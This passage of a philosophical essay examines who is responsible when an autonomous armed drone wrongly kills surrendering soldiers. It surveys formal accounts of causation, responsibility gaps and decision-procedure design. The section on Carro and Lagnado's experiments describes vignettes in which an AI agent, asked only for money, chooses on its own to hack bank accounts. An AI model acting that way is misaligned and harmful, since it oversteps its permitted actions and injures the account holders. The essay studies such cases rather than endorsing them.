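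All these numbers are small because they average over the patrols on which nothing goes wrong. They also depend on whose beliefs we use. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. A lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known, and calculate blame from the beliefs a competent doctor would have had. Likewise, if a commander ignored a test report showing that the drone errs on 20% of patrols, we could reasonably set the commander's degree of blame at 0.2.

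### "The machine chose this target" or "the drone was sent"?

The but-for test picked out the strike alone partly because the equation has no variable for the drone being sent. Let P stand for the drone being on patrol:

P = L1 or L2

H = P and S

Now P is a difference-maker too, because nobody would have died without a patrol. We therefore cannot use the test to decide whether the soldiers died because the machine chose this target or because the drone was sent.

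List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, offer a stricter account of difference-making that may help. Their subject is whether an intention can cause an action when the state of the brain is already enough to produce it. They hold that F makes a difference to G if and only if

1. G is present in all relevantly similar situations in which F is present, and
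2. G is absent in all relevantly similar situations in which F is absent.

Himmelreich's account of control imposes much the same conditions on an order and its outcome.

List and Menzies use the conditions to find the right level of detail for describing a cause. Suppose a drug cures an illness at any dose of 150 mg or more, and a patient takes 150 mg and recovers. "A dose above 50 mg" is not specific enough to be the cause, because a patient who took 100 mg would not have recovered. "A dose of exactly 150 mg" is too specific, because 200 mg would also have worked. A dose of at least 150 mg made the difference. Similarly, if a pigeon pecks at all red objects and nothing else, and is shown a crimson one, it pecks because the object is red, not because it is crimson.

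"The drone was sent" is too general, like "a dose above 50 mg", because 98% of patrols end without a wrongful strike. "The drone classified the column as a legitimate target" meets both conditions, as long as the drone attacks the columns it classifies this way and no others. A complete record of the activity in the drone's neural network would be too specific, like "exactly 150 mg", if slightly different activity would have led to the same classification. On this account, then, "the machine chose this target" best describes the cause of these deaths.

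The risk of such deaths has a different cause. The risk was 2% rather than zero because at least one operator launched the drone. "Operator 1 launched" is too specific to be the cause, because the risk would have been the same if only operator 2 had launched it.

The answer also depends on which situations count as relevantly similar. Suppose the earlier drone, which recognises surrender only by a white flag, meets soldiers who surrender without one. If it would meet and attack such soldiers on every relevantly similar patrol, "the drone was sent" satisfies both conditions for the deaths themselves. So the more systematic the drone's flaw, the stronger the case that sending it made the difference.

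However, I would not rely much on the account to choose between the operators and the machine. List and Menzies mainly compare descriptions of the same thing at different levels, such as an intention and the brain state that realises it. The launch and the classification are separate, successive events, and both can be causes. List and Menzies also set aside causes that only make their effects probable, and most people would describe a launch with a 2% risk as that kind of cause.

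List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defines a system as having causal control over its actions if its intentional states, such as its beliefs and goals, make the difference to them. List thinks a system has free will if it has this control, is an intentional agent, and has alternatives to choose from. We should attribute these features to a machine if we have good explanatory reasons to do so. For example, if the best explanation of a drone's strike on a column is that the drone took the column for a hostile force and aimed to destroy such forces, the drone plausibly had causal control over the strike. But this does not show that the drone is to blame, because free will is at most one requirement for moral responsibility.

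### A definition of responsibility for AI systems

Beckers goes further and defines moral responsibility in a form that an AI system could use in making decisions. An agent who performs an action is responsible for an outcome if it had control over the action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent met an epistemic condition, a condition about its beliefs. It meets this condition if it believed that some alternative action would either

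- have made the outcome less likely, or
- have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it.

Beckers developed this definition to correct an influential one by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees. They count an agent as responsible for an outcome if its action passes the NESS test and it failed to minimise the probability of causing that outcome. Beckers objects that their game-theoretic version of the test connects strategies directly to outcomes, without the steps in between. It therefore cannot represent a case where two assassins fire and the faster one's bullet makes the victim fall out of the path of the other bullet.

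Adding the intermediate steps creates a new problem. If the faster assassin had not fired, the slower one's bullet would have hit the victim, and the NESS test would count not firing as a cause of the death because it allowed that bullet to hit. Beckers finds this absurd and also requires that some alternative action would not have caused the outcome along the same path or part of it.

The disagreement about beliefs is over whether agents should try to avoid the harm or avoid causing it. In Beckers's example, two assassins each have a switch connected to a bomb. Assassin 2 thinks there is a 60% chance that assassin 1 will turn on switch 1, which would set off the bomb regardless of switch 2. Turning on switch 2 makes the explosion certain. But because of the wiring, assassin 2 has a 40% chance of causing the explosion by turning on switch 2 and a 60% chance by leaving it off. Assassin 2 turns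 it on, and the bomb explodes because assassin 1 did nothing. Under Braham and van Hees's condition, assassin 2 is not responsible, having chosen the action less likely to cause the explosion. Beckers holds assassin 2 responsible for raising the probability of an explosion from 60% to 100%. Beckers seems clearly right, since otherwise people could escape responsibility by making a harm more likely in a way that hid their own part in it.

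Both operators in the two-launcher case are responsible on this definition. Each launch is a cause under the NESS test, and the added requirement does not change that here. An operator who thought the other might hold back believed that launching raised the risk. An operator who was certain the other would launch believed that launching did not raise the risk, but could still have avoided causing any deaths by holding back. Beckers added this second way of meeting the condition to handle cases such as a firing squad, where nobody would otherwise be responsible if each member was sure the others would shoot.

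Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, different from Chockler and Halpern's. It adds the increase in the probability of the outcome to α times any increase in the probability of causing it, where α is a weight that Beckers leaves open. With a 2% risk, the results are:

| Person | Degree |
|---|---|
| Commander in the one-operator case | 0.02 + 0.02α |
| Operator who thought the other had a 50% chance of launching | 0.01 + 0.02α |
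| Operator who was certain the other would launch | 0.02α |

An operator's degree therefore depends heavily on α if the operator expected the other to launch.

The definition can also make the drone responsible, but only because Beckers assumes that it has control. Beckers sets aside the debate about free will and treats an AI system as controlling any action that results from its program operating correctly. This excludes a drone that an enemy has hacked. It is less clear whether it excludes a drone that runs its software exactly as written and misclassifies a column, since engineers might call that either correct operation or a failure. The assumption also doesn't settle whether the commander had control too.

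Suppose the drone does have control over the strike. If it estimated a 3% chance that the soldiers were surrendering and could have held fire, it meets the condition about beliefs and is responsible for their deaths. If it was instead certain that they were hostile, it is not responsible, even though it made the same mistake and was overconfident as well. We could reply that a human pilot should have been less certain, but for a drone the natural reply is that its makers should have trained it better, which shifts attention back to people.

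Beckers can accept that nobody should blame the drone, because responsibility as Beckers defines it comes before blame and does not imply it. The definition therefore does not refute Sparrow, who denies that punishing a machine can be appropriate.

### What people say when asked

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) examines how people judge causation when both a person and an AI system contribute to a harm. In five online experiments, participants from the UK and the US read about someone losing money because of hacked bank accounts. They rated from 0 to 100 how far each party caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could foresee the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each party's contribution.

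The first experiment had 50 participants, and each of the others had about 160. The mean causality ratings in the first three were:

| What happened | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack (experiment 1) | 42 | 80 |
| User orders hacking, AI does it (experiment 2) | 82 | 62 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack (experiment 2) | 51 | 80 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking (experiment 2) | 48 | 78 |
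| AI orders hacking, human does it (experiment 3) | 83 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses to hack (experiment 3) | 92 | 25 |

The differences were moderate to large. In experiment 1, the AI and the user differed by 0.78 standard deviations, and in experiment 2 the differences ranged from 0.52 to 0.69. Participants considered the AI more of a cause when it chose the means, but letting it choose the goal as well made no significant further difference. When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, participants considered the human more of a cause than the AI, whether the human gave the order or carried it out.

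Experiment 4 added a developer who had either ignored the results of security tests or failed to run them. Participants rated the developer as a strong cause of the harm in both versions. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user, especially when the user had only asked for money, but had little effect on their ratings of the AI. Experiment 5 split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, participants rated the tool at 78, the language model at 69 and the user at 25. In the matching version of experiment 2, they had rated the user at 51.

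The one-operator case most resembles the versions where the user sets a goal and the AI chooses the means, so many people would probably see the drone as more of a cause than the commander. But asking for money is more innocent than sending out an armed drone with a known error rate, so participants might judge the commander more harshly.

In *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, Chockler (2016) reports that the 1/(k + 1) measure broadly matches how people allocate responsibility, but it does not predict these ratings. If the hacking required both an order from the user and its execution by the AI, each has degree 1, but participants gave the user 82 and the AI 62. They did not think the losses were any more likely without one than without the other, so their causal judgments evidently depended on more than whether each party made a difference to the outcome.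 In experiment 1, 26% of participants' written explanations mentioned intention or foreseeability, 20% autonomy and 18% the violation of norms.

Carro and Lagnado describe their work as explanatory and descriptive, and do not claim that the participants were right. The ratings matter in practice because courts often rely on common sense about causation. But the ratings do not settle who is responsible, since people can attribute causation in ways they could not justify. Participants gave the AI blame ratings above 70 when it chose to hack, but this does not establish whether a machine can deserve blame. The user in experiment 5 made the same innocent request as the user in experiment 2, but received half the causal rating when the story described the AI as two components.

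## Who had the power to prevent the harm?

People often excuse someone who could not have avoided what happened. Each operator in the two-launcher case has this excuse, because the soldiers would have died even if that operator had held back. The excuse is valid in much of the formal work on responsibility, where a party is responsible for a harm only if it had the power to prevent it.

### The principle of alternative possibilities

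Under the principle of alternative possibilities, people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, treat this principle as a definition of responsibility and credit it to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Frankfurt stated it in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) in order to argue that it is false.

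In Frankfurt's first example, Jones decides to do something for reasons of his own. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does exactly that. Jones would have given in to the threat, but he acts only because of his earlier decision. A critic could object that Jones was still free to defy the threat and take the penalty. So Frankfurt introduces Black, who, like the device in the voter's brain, would step in only if Jones were about to decide against Black's wishes. Black never has to, and Jones seems just as responsible as if Black had not been there. Frankfurt proposes a weaker principle, under which people are not responsible for something if they did it *only because* they could not have done otherwise.

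The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) sets out one reply, which is that Black needs some sign of what Jones will decide. If the sign guarantees the decision, something had already determined Jones's choice, and many defenders of the principle would deny that he was responsible. If it doesn't, Jones could still have decided differently. Frankfurt's supporters have answered with cases that need no such sign, and philosophers remain divided.

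Unlike Jones, each operator could have done otherwise, by not launching, but neither could have prevented the deaths alone. In 1978 the philosopher Peter van Inwagen proposed a separate principle for such cases, that people are responsible for a consequence of their actions only if they could have prevented it. William Rowe's counterexample is a person who throws a switch that sends a train towards a dog, not knowing that someone else would have thrown it if they hadn't. Rowe holds this person responsible for the dog's death. The operators are in a similar position, except that both of them acted.

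Jiang and Naumov require even more than van Inwagen does. Under their test, by which neither factory on the river was responsible, a party is responsible only if it could have prevented the harm whatever the others did. In many US states, a death row prisoner gets clemency only if both the clemency board and the governor support it. If both refuse and the prisoner is later proved innocent, neither is responsible under this test. The two operators aren't responsible under it either.

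The test can also pick out the wrong person. Naumov's uncle once braked at a yellow light, and the lorry behind hit his car. The lorry driver could not have stopped in time, but the uncle could have avoided the collision by driving on. The test therefore makes the uncle responsible and excuses the lorry driver. If the lorry was following too closely, most people would hold its driver responsible instead, but the model starts after the driver chose how closely to follow.

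### What a game tree adds

A game tree can represent the order in which people act and what they know at the time. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Christel Baier, Florian Funke and Rupak Majumdar, 2021) uses trees in which each ending is labelled only by whether the harm happened. Each branching point, or state, belongs either to a player, who chooses the next branch, or to Nature, which represents chance. A path from the start to an ending is a play. An information set is a group of states that a player cannot tell apart when choosing.

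With the drone as a player, the two-launcher case looks like this:

1. Operator 1 launches or holds back.
2. Operator 2 launches or holds back. There are two possible states here, one for each choice by operator 1, and they form a single information set because operator 2 does not know what operator 1 did.
3. If either operator launched, the drone comes upon the surrendering soldiers and strikes or holds fire.

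Baier, Funke and Majumdar define three kinds of responsibility, all of which apply to coalitions as well as to single players:

- **Forward responsibility:** at the start, the coalition has a strategy that rules out the harm, whatever the other players and Nature do.
- **Strategic backward responsibility:** the harm has happened, and at some point along the way the coalition had a strategy that would have ruled it out, given what it knew at that point.
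- **Causal backward responsibility:** the coalition could have prevented the harm by acting differently, if the other players had kept to their strategies and Nature had made the same moves.

The coalition must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it passes the same test. Otherwise we could add any bystander to a coalition and call them responsible. Members of a coalition share what they know.

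A game called matching pennies shows how knowledge affects responsibility. Two players each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice, and the harm is that they choose differently. Suppose one picks heads and the other tails. Each has causal backward responsibility, because either could have prevented the mismatch given what the other did. But neither has strategic backward responsibility as an individual, because neither could have known which side to pick. The pair has it jointly, because together they could have agreed on heads. In a larger version of the game, Nature tosses a coin and a player sees the result before choosing. A player who then picks the wrong side has strategic backward responsibility as an individual.

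The same distinction applies to the firing squad in which only one of ten rifles has a live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet is causally responsible alone, but strategic responsibility belongs only to all ten together, since nobody knew which rifle was live. Naumov and Tao likewise hold that when information is incomplete, having a strategy to prevent the harm is not enough, and the agent must also know what that strategy is.

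Baier, Funke and Majumdar's main theorem links the forward and strategic notions. It applies to games in which no player forgets what they have done or observed. In such a game, a coalition has forward responsibility if and only if

1. for every play that ends in harm, it contains a coalition with strategic backward responsibility, and
2. no smaller part of it meets condition 1.

One direction of the theorem is easy to prove, because a coalition that could rule out the harm from the start had that power on every play. The proof of the other direction, in the full version of the paper, uses the first point on each harmful play at which the coalition could still have prevented the harm. Because the members remember their past and share their knowledge, they can tell these points apart where it matters and combine the strategies for each point into one plan. The theorem means that people who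 analyse a launch procedure in advance and people who investigate an accident afterwards are studying the same power.

### Who could have stopped the drone?

The minimal coalitions able to prevent the harm are as follows:

| Case | Drone as a player | Drone's error as a chance move |
|---|---|---|
| One-operator | {commander}, {drone} | {commander} |
| Two-launcher | {operator 1, operator 2}, {drone} | {operator 1, operator 2} |

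If the drone is treated as a player, it can always prevent the harm by holding fire, even if it cannot tell surrendering soldiers from hostile ones, because only a wrongful strike counts as harm here. If letting hostile soldiers pass also counted, a drone that could not tell the two apart would have no option that always prevents harm, much as in the game of matching pennies, and would no longer have strategic responsibility alone.

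Operator 1 and the drone are not a minimal coalition, because the drone is enough on its own. All three kinds of responsibility give the same coalitions for the patrol on which both operators launched.

The commander counts as having had the power to prevent the harm however we model the drone, since there would have been no strike without a launch. This is only a weak reason to doubt that the one-operator case leaves a responsibility gap. As on Himmelreich's account of control, the commander would count even if the chance of a wrongful strike were one in a billion. So would an engineer who could have stopped the project, if the tree began early enough to include that decision. Sparrow could also reply that being able to decide whether to launch the drone doesn't give the commander power over whom it attacks.

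The three notions give different results if only operator 1 launches. Operator 1 alone then has causal responsibility, because operator 2 held back. But strategic responsibility still belongs only to the two operators together, because operator 1 could not rule out that operator 2 would launch. This seems too lenient towards the only person who sent the drone. Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, assign no probabilities to other people's choices, partly because doing so would create excuses they do not want to allow. They also argue that raising the probability of a harm is a ground for responsibility separate from causing it. On that view, operator 1 could be responsible because launching raises the risk from zero to 2% if operator 2 holds back.

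Strategies can also depend on what others do. Suppose operator 2 can see operator 1's choice and always copies it. If both launch, operator 1 is individually causally responsible, because if operator 1 had held back, operator 2 would have too. Baier, Funke and Majumdar similarly assign extra causal responsibility to an accident bystander whose failure to help led the next bystander not to help.

Suppose a timer replaces operator 2 and launches the drone at noon regardless of what anyone does. If the drone's error is a chance move, no coalition could have prevented the harm, and nobody is responsible in any of the three senses. Frankfurt's reasoning suggests otherwise. He remarks in a footnote that a machine, or even natural forces, could replace Black without weakening his example. If a colleague's readiness to launch does not excuse operator 1, it is hard to see why a timer should excuse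 him.

Another difficulty is that the forward and strategic notions require a guarantee. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) describe two self-driving cars whose paths cross on a snowy road. Neither brakes, and they crash. If both had braked, the first would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop and the second a 60% chance, which leaves a 12% chance of a crash. No coalition could have guaranteed safety, so nobody has forward responsibility, even though braking would have helped. Mu and Najib instead measure how far the cars could have reduced the probability of a crash, here from 100% to 12%, and treat the difference of 88 percentage points as the responsibility to be divided. In the two-launcher case, with the error treated as a chance move, the difference is 2 percentage points. Mu and Najib do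 not claim to have formalised moral responsibility.

### Player or chance move?

These definitions do not determine whether the drone should be a player. Baier, Funke and Majumdar assume that players have agency, meaning that they can plan, act intentionally and distinguish the possible outcomes, and that they are aware of the game and of each other. A drone that does not know what surrender is, or that two people could have launched it, hardly fits this description. But the calculations use nothing about the players' minds except what the information sets record.

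When Baier, Funke and Majumdar translate a causal model into a game, they turn every variable the model explains into a player. The strike variable S would become a player even if it stood for a jammed bomb release. Kerkhove and colleagues separate agents from their environment, but they take the list of agents as given. In their example of a partly automated car with a distracted driver, the list includes the obstacle-detection system.

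The choice can also affect what we conclude about the people. In *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems*, Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann (2024) require the modeller to divide a system's states in advance into those that belong to actors, those that are adversarial and those that are auxiliary. If the drone's state is adversarial, the two operators have to cooperate to prevent the harm, as before. If it is auxiliary, the method gives control of it to whoever is trying to prevent the harm. In the calculation, the drone then holds fire, so the operators aren't needed to prevent the harm and neither has any responsibility. Auxiliary states are meant for things like bookkeeping steps, so this would be a poor use of the label, but only the modeller's judgment rules it out.

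Mu and Najib's yes-or-no test is sensitive in a different way. It counts a party as responsible if the party belongs to a group whose strategies guarantee the harm, and the rest of the group could not guarantee it without that party. If the drone is a player that always strikes, operator 1 and the drone together guarantee the harm, so operator 1 is responsible, and so is operator 2. With a 2% chance move instead, no strategy guarantees the harm, so neither operator is responsible. Mu and Najib's measure of degree of responsibility avoids this result.

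Hiller and colleagues offer a third option, the "ambiguity node", for events that nobody chooses and whose probabilities nobody knows. Their example is a deer that may or may not move out of a car's way. An ambiguity node would suit a drone in a new region where nobody has measured its error rate. The coalitions that could have prevented the harm are the same as with a chance move, because a guarantee has to hold whatever happens at the node.

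In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) say that modellers often assume a causal model without much justification. They propose that an agent is, roughly, a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A jammed bomb release fails this test, but a drone that learns in the field would pass if it changed its targeting when strikes had different results. It is less clear whether a drone with frozen software passes, because different effects during training would have changed its behaviour, but it can no longer adapt. Passing would not make a drone blameworthy, since many animals would pass too.

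Both ways of modelling the drone leave something out. Modelling its error as a chance move treats it like bad weather, although engineers could have made it less likely. Modelling the drone as a player makes it responsible, but nobody can usefully demand an answer from it. Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. But the drone counted as responsible because it could have held fire, and its owners could not do that for it. A better model would add the engineers and buyers as players whose earlier choices set the error rate, and so show what they themselves could have prevented.

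### Suzy, Billy and two assassins

Baier, Funke and Majumdar prefer games to Halpern's account of causation because they want to compare only agents' choices. In the case of Suzy and Billy, Halpern's modified definition makes Suzy's throw the only cause because it holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. They object that this fact was nobody's decision. They replace the children with two assassins who, unaware of each other, shoot someone at the same moment. Physics may determine whose bullet arrives first, but we would hold both assassins responsible. Under their own notion of causation, which they prove equivalent to the but-for test applied to groups, the two assassins are a cause together but not individually.

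The best reply is that the example is about blame, while Halpern's definition is about causation. Both assassins tried to kill, and we can blame them equally for that, even if only one succeeded. Criminal law has a separate offence of attempted murder for this reason, and Hiller and colleagues mention attempts as a familiar case of responsibility without causation. We cannot learn from the game whose bullet killed the victim.

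The complaint about agency is also weaker than it looks, because Baier, Funke and Majumdar's own notion of causation holds Nature's moves fixed, and Nature is not an agent either. They could answer that Nature's moves are independent of the players' choices, whereas Billy's rock missed only because Suzy's had already broken the bottle. That is a fair reason to distrust an imagined case in which Suzy does not throw and Billy's rock still misses. But holding a fact fixed does not make anyone responsible for it, so Kerkhove and colleagues can count only agents' choices as causes and still use facts about the environment to trace how the harm came about. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) adapts this kind of causation to agents who make a series of decisions.

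Baier, Funke and Majumdar claim that games have a second advantage, because a computer can check whether a coalition is responsible in time polynomial in the size of the game. The comparison with causal models is not quite fair, because a game tree can be much larger than the equations it represents. The equations for twenty yes-or-no variables fit on a page, but the corresponding tree has over a million endings.

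## Can a decision procedure guarantee that someone is always responsible?

In the two-launcher case, the launch procedure left neither operator able to prevent the deaths alone, and an armed force could choose a different procedure. Some procedures ensure that somebody is responsible whatever happens, but they usually do so by giving one party the power to decide the outcome alone, and in the two-launcher case that party is the drone.

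### Voids and fragmentation

Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, call an outcome a responsibility void if several people brought it about but none of them is responsible for it. A well-known candidate is the discursive dilemma. Suppose three officers vote separately on whether a drone is reliable, whether the region is suitable and whether the mission is necessary, and will send the drone only if each claim wins a majority. Each officer rejects a different claim and accepts the other two. Every claim passes by two votes to one, so the drone flies, although all three officers think it should not. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that nobody is responsible in such cases, because everybody opposed the result.

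In 2011, Braham and van Hees replied that any member of such a committee could have voted strategically. In the drone case, one more vote against any of the claims would have kept the drone on the ground. A responsibility void remains only if we think it wrong to vote against one's honest opinion, which seems a poor excuse when lives are at stake. They also described voids that arise because everyone has a justified but false belief, and judged both kinds to be rare in committees. In *The Problem of No Hands* (2022), Duijf and Van De Putte examined whether voids can arise even if members may vote insincerely.

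Responsibility voids are easier to find outside committees. For example, two friends arrange to meet but forget to say where, and one goes to Grand Central Station while the other goes to Café Central. Neither is responsible for the missed meeting, because neither had a choice that would have made missing each other less likely.

The two-launcher case has no responsibility void on Braham and van Hees's account, because each launch was a cause under the NESS test and holding back would have made each operator less likely to cause the deaths.

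People can also be responsible for different features of the same outcome, which Braham and van Hees call fragmentation. Suppose a hiring committee is split equally between Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. Ben and Alice are social choice theorists, and Charlie is an econometrician. Those who voted for Alice are responsible for the department hiring a social choice theorist, but not for it hiring a man. The reverse is true of those who voted for Charlie, and only the chair is responsible for every feature.

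Their theorem states that a procedure that never produces voids or fragmentation must have a dictator, someone who can force any outcome whatever the others do. They don't want dictators, or voids either, because voids could let managers escape blame for corporate disasters. So they accept fragmentation, although it has odd results. For example, on their account, Floridians who voted for Ralph Nader in the 2000 US presidential election are responsible for George W. Bush's victory, because voting for Al Gore would have made them less likely to cause it.

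The theorem is less restrictive than it sounds. It shows only that some combination of choices and beliefs would lead to a void or to fragmentation, and that combination may never occur in practice.

### Elected dictatorships

In their paper on responsibility gaps, Naumov and Tao use the stricter test, under which a party is responsible for a result only if it could have guaranteed the opposite at some point during the procedure. They represent a procedure that ends in Yes or No as a tree. A party is a **dictator** at a point in the tree if it can guarantee Yes from there and can also guarantee No. A procedure is an **elected dictatorship** if every path through the tree contains a point at which someone is a dictator.

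For example, a university dean can answer a question herself or pass it to a committee of three, which decides by majority vote. No committee member can guarantee either result, so none of them is ever responsible. The dean is responsible even if she delegates the decision, because she could have decided the opposite at the start.

Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure has no responsibility gap if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. An elected dictatorship has no gap because the dictator could always have guaranteed the result that did not happen. For the other direction, suppose a procedure has no gap, but one of its paths has no dictator. Suppose also that Ann can guarantee Yes at the first point on that path where anyone can guarantee either result. She cannot also guarantee No, or she would be a dictator. Nobody else can guarantee No either, because two people cannot guarantee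 opposite results at the same time. The process can then continue to Yes without anyone ever gaining the power to guarantee No. Since there is no gap, someone must be responsible for that Yes, and must have been able to guarantee No at an earlier point. This is a contradiction, because nobody could guarantee either result before Ann could.

To apply the theorem to the drone, we can first ask only who is responsible for whether it flies:

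| Who must order the launch | Responsible if it flies | Responsible if it stays |
|---|---|---|
| The commander | commander | commander |
| Either of two operators | nobody | both operators |
| Both operators | both operators | nobody |

The commander is a dictator over the flight, so there is no responsibility gap. The other two rules have no dictator, and each leaves a gap on one side.

If the drone is also treated as a player, it is a dictator once it meets the surrendering soldiers, because it can guarantee either that they die or that they live. In the two-launcher case, it is the only dictator on the path to the deaths. This closes the formal gap, but no person is responsible. If the drone had needed orders from both operators, each operator could have prevented the deaths, and both would be responsible along with the drone.

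It would be more useful to require that at least one human is responsible for every harm. The one-operator case and a rule that requires both operators' orders meet this requirement, but the two-launcher case does not. Naumov (2026), in *Responsible Mechanism Design*, similarly suggests that we may need to restrict accountability to proper moral agents. Requiring human responsibility only for harm doesn't call for a dictator, because nobody has to be responsible for the soldiers surviving. Jiang and Naumov consider only responsibility for harm in their work on sequential procedures, and point out that many procedures then avoid gaps without a dictator.

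### Responsibility for doing nothing

Requiring both orders can leave nobody responsible for a failure to act, as Naumov and Tao illustrate with the Two-person Rule for Minuteman missiles. The President must authorise a launch before the two officers turn their keys, so any of the three can stop it. Suppose an enemy attacks with nuclear weapons and the President does not order a retaliation. Nobody is responsible for this failure, because the President could not guarantee that both officers would turn their keys. The same is true if the President gives the order and one officer refuses. This gap may be tolerable for an armed drone, but it would be worse for a system that sends out ambulances.

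Most people would say that the President is responsible for deciding not to retaliate. This fits a second definition of responsibility, under which people are responsible for "seeing to it" that something happens if their action made it unavoidable. Naumov counts an agent as responsible under either definition, so the President is responsible, and so is an officer who refuses to turn the key. But the second definition does not make either operator in the two-launcher case responsible for the deaths. Each saw to it that the drone went on patrol, but neither saw to it that the soldiers died, because the drone could still have held fire.

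### When people don't know how to prevent the harm

The theorem also changes when people lack information. In 2017, two candidates for a council seat in Northumberland received equal numbers of votes and drew straws. Suppose Alice holds a long and a short straw, and Bob picks one without knowing which is which. He always has a winning choice, but he is not responsible for missing it, because he could not know what it was. For procedures like this, Naumov and Tao prove two weaker statements:

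- If every path has a dictator who knows how to bring about either result, there is no gap.
- If there is no gap, every path has someone who knows how to bring about one result and has a strategy for the other, perhaps without knowing what it is.

The converse of each statement is false. Suppose Bob can also give up the seat without drawing a straw. He meets the condition in the second statement because he knows how to lose and one of the straws would make him win. But if he draws the wrong straw, nobody is responsible for his defeat.

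A drone that must attack hostile soldiers and spare surrendering ones is in Bob's position if it cannot tell them apart. In that version of the two-launcher case, not even the drone is responsible, so there is again a responsibility gap.

The equivalence also fails if a procedure has three possible results, because someone may be able to rule out any one of them without being able to impose any of them.

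### Responsibility for the gap itself

Jiang and Naumov, in their paper on higher-order responsibility, look for someone who could have prevented the responsibility gap, rather than the harm itself. Suppose each of their two factories has enough pollutant to kill the fish, and factory B sees what factory A did before making its own choice. If A holds back and B dumps its waste, B is responsible because it could have saved the fish. If A dumps its waste, nobody is responsible, because A could not control B and B can no longer save the fish. But A is second-order responsible, because it could have prevented this gap by holding back. B would then have been responsible for any dead fish.

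With three factories there can be a second-order gap, in which nobody could have prevented the first gap, and someone may be third-order responsible for that second gap. Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* parties each act once, in a fixed order, and some combination of choices avoids the harm, then for each harm, at least one party is responsible at order *n* or lower.

This works less well for the operators. Suppose they act in turn, both launch, and the drone's error is a chance move. Operator 1 is then second-order responsible, but operator 2 is not responsible at any order. It seems wrong to excuse operator 2 completely for doing the same thing a moment later. The theorem also does not apply to the two-launcher case as defined, because the operators choose simultaneously. Neither operator can prevent the gap alone, and moving to higher orders does not help.

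If the drone is treated as a player that acts last, there is no responsibility gap, because the drone could always have held fire. This protects the operators who launched it from higher-order responsibility, which is responsibility for such a gap.

Jiang and Naumov prefer their approach over group responsibility because members of a group can each blame the others. But in the two-launcher case, holding both operators responsible as a group seems closer to the truth than excusing one of them. Being responsible for the lack of a culprit is also a weaker charge than being responsible for the deaths.

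Checking a procedure for gaps can be very hard. We have to verify that *for every* combination of choices that ends in harm, *there is* a party with an alternative that would have prevented the harm *for every* later choice. Jiang and Naumov prove that this problem is Π₃-complete when the procedure is described by a compact formula rather than a full game tree. This means it is as hard as any problem with this pattern of three alternating steps. With responsibility up to order *d*, the number of steps rises to 2*d* + 1. A fast general method for such problems exists only if P = NP. This difficulty does not matter for two operators, whose choices fit in a small table, but it could matter for hundreds of AI agents.

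### When several parties are responsible

A procedure can also make several parties responsible for one outcome, which is called diffusion of responsibility. In the one-operator case, the commander and the drone could each have prevented the deaths, so responsibility is diffuse if the drone counts as a player. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, regard diffusion as generally undesirable because people may leave others to act and then blame one another.

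Naumov and Tao give the example of a bill that fails because the US President vetoes it and Congress doesn't override the veto. Responsibility is diffuse because both are responsible: the President could have signed the bill, and Congress could have overridden the veto. For procedures in which parties act in turn and see all earlier moves, Naumov and Tao prove that only elected dictatorships avoid such diffusion. With just two parties, one of them must be a dictator from the start. However, having a dictator is not enough to prevent diffusion. If we treat Congress as a single agent that can always override a veto, it is a dictator over every bill, but responsibility is still diffuse when it lets a veto stand.

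Mohsen and Naumov see an advantage in having several responsible parties. In a second version of their six-factory example, three AI agents control two factories each. The factories discharge waste in turn, each into one of two lakes, and four loads kill the fish in a lake. After the first three discharges, at most one lake is still in danger, and its fish die only if two different agents both discharge into it, so either agent can save them even if the other malfunctions.

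They call this two-oversight, and define *k*-oversight as a guarantee that at least *k* agents are responsible for every harm. If any division of control achieves *k*-oversight, then *k* agents are enough to achieve it, and a polynomial-time algorithm can find a suitable division. For armed drones, this seems a better goal than avoiding diffusion, because preventing a death matters more than having only one person to blame for it. But the agents must also fail independently, and three copies of the same model may all make the same mistake.

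Naumov proposes a new field, responsible mechanism design, to develop procedures with properties like these. One of its tools is to make parties act in sequence. Suppose two self-driving cars approach a junction and will crash if both slow down or both keep their speed. If they choose at the same time, neither can guarantee that they won't crash. If one chooses first and tells the other, the second can always avoid a crash, which closes the responsibility gap and makes the junction safer.

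Other tools improve the assignment of responsibility without making anyone safer. Naumov suggests hiding information from some parties, so that they aren't responsible for harms they didn't know how to prevent. The two-launcher case already hides information in this way. If operator 2 could see that operator 1 had held back, operator 2 would be the only person responsible for launching the drone.

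Naumov also suggests redistributing control, using the example of the self-driving Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in 2018. The car's autopilot could pass control to the human driver a few seconds before a collision. In Naumov's model, both the autopilot and the driver could have prevented the death. If only the driver could decide when to take over, the autopilot could no longer guarantee safety and the driver alone would be responsible. This removes the diffusion of responsibility, but it makes the driver answer for a collision that a better autopilot might have avoided, and the model does not show that the change would save pedestrians.

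### The Accountability Horizon

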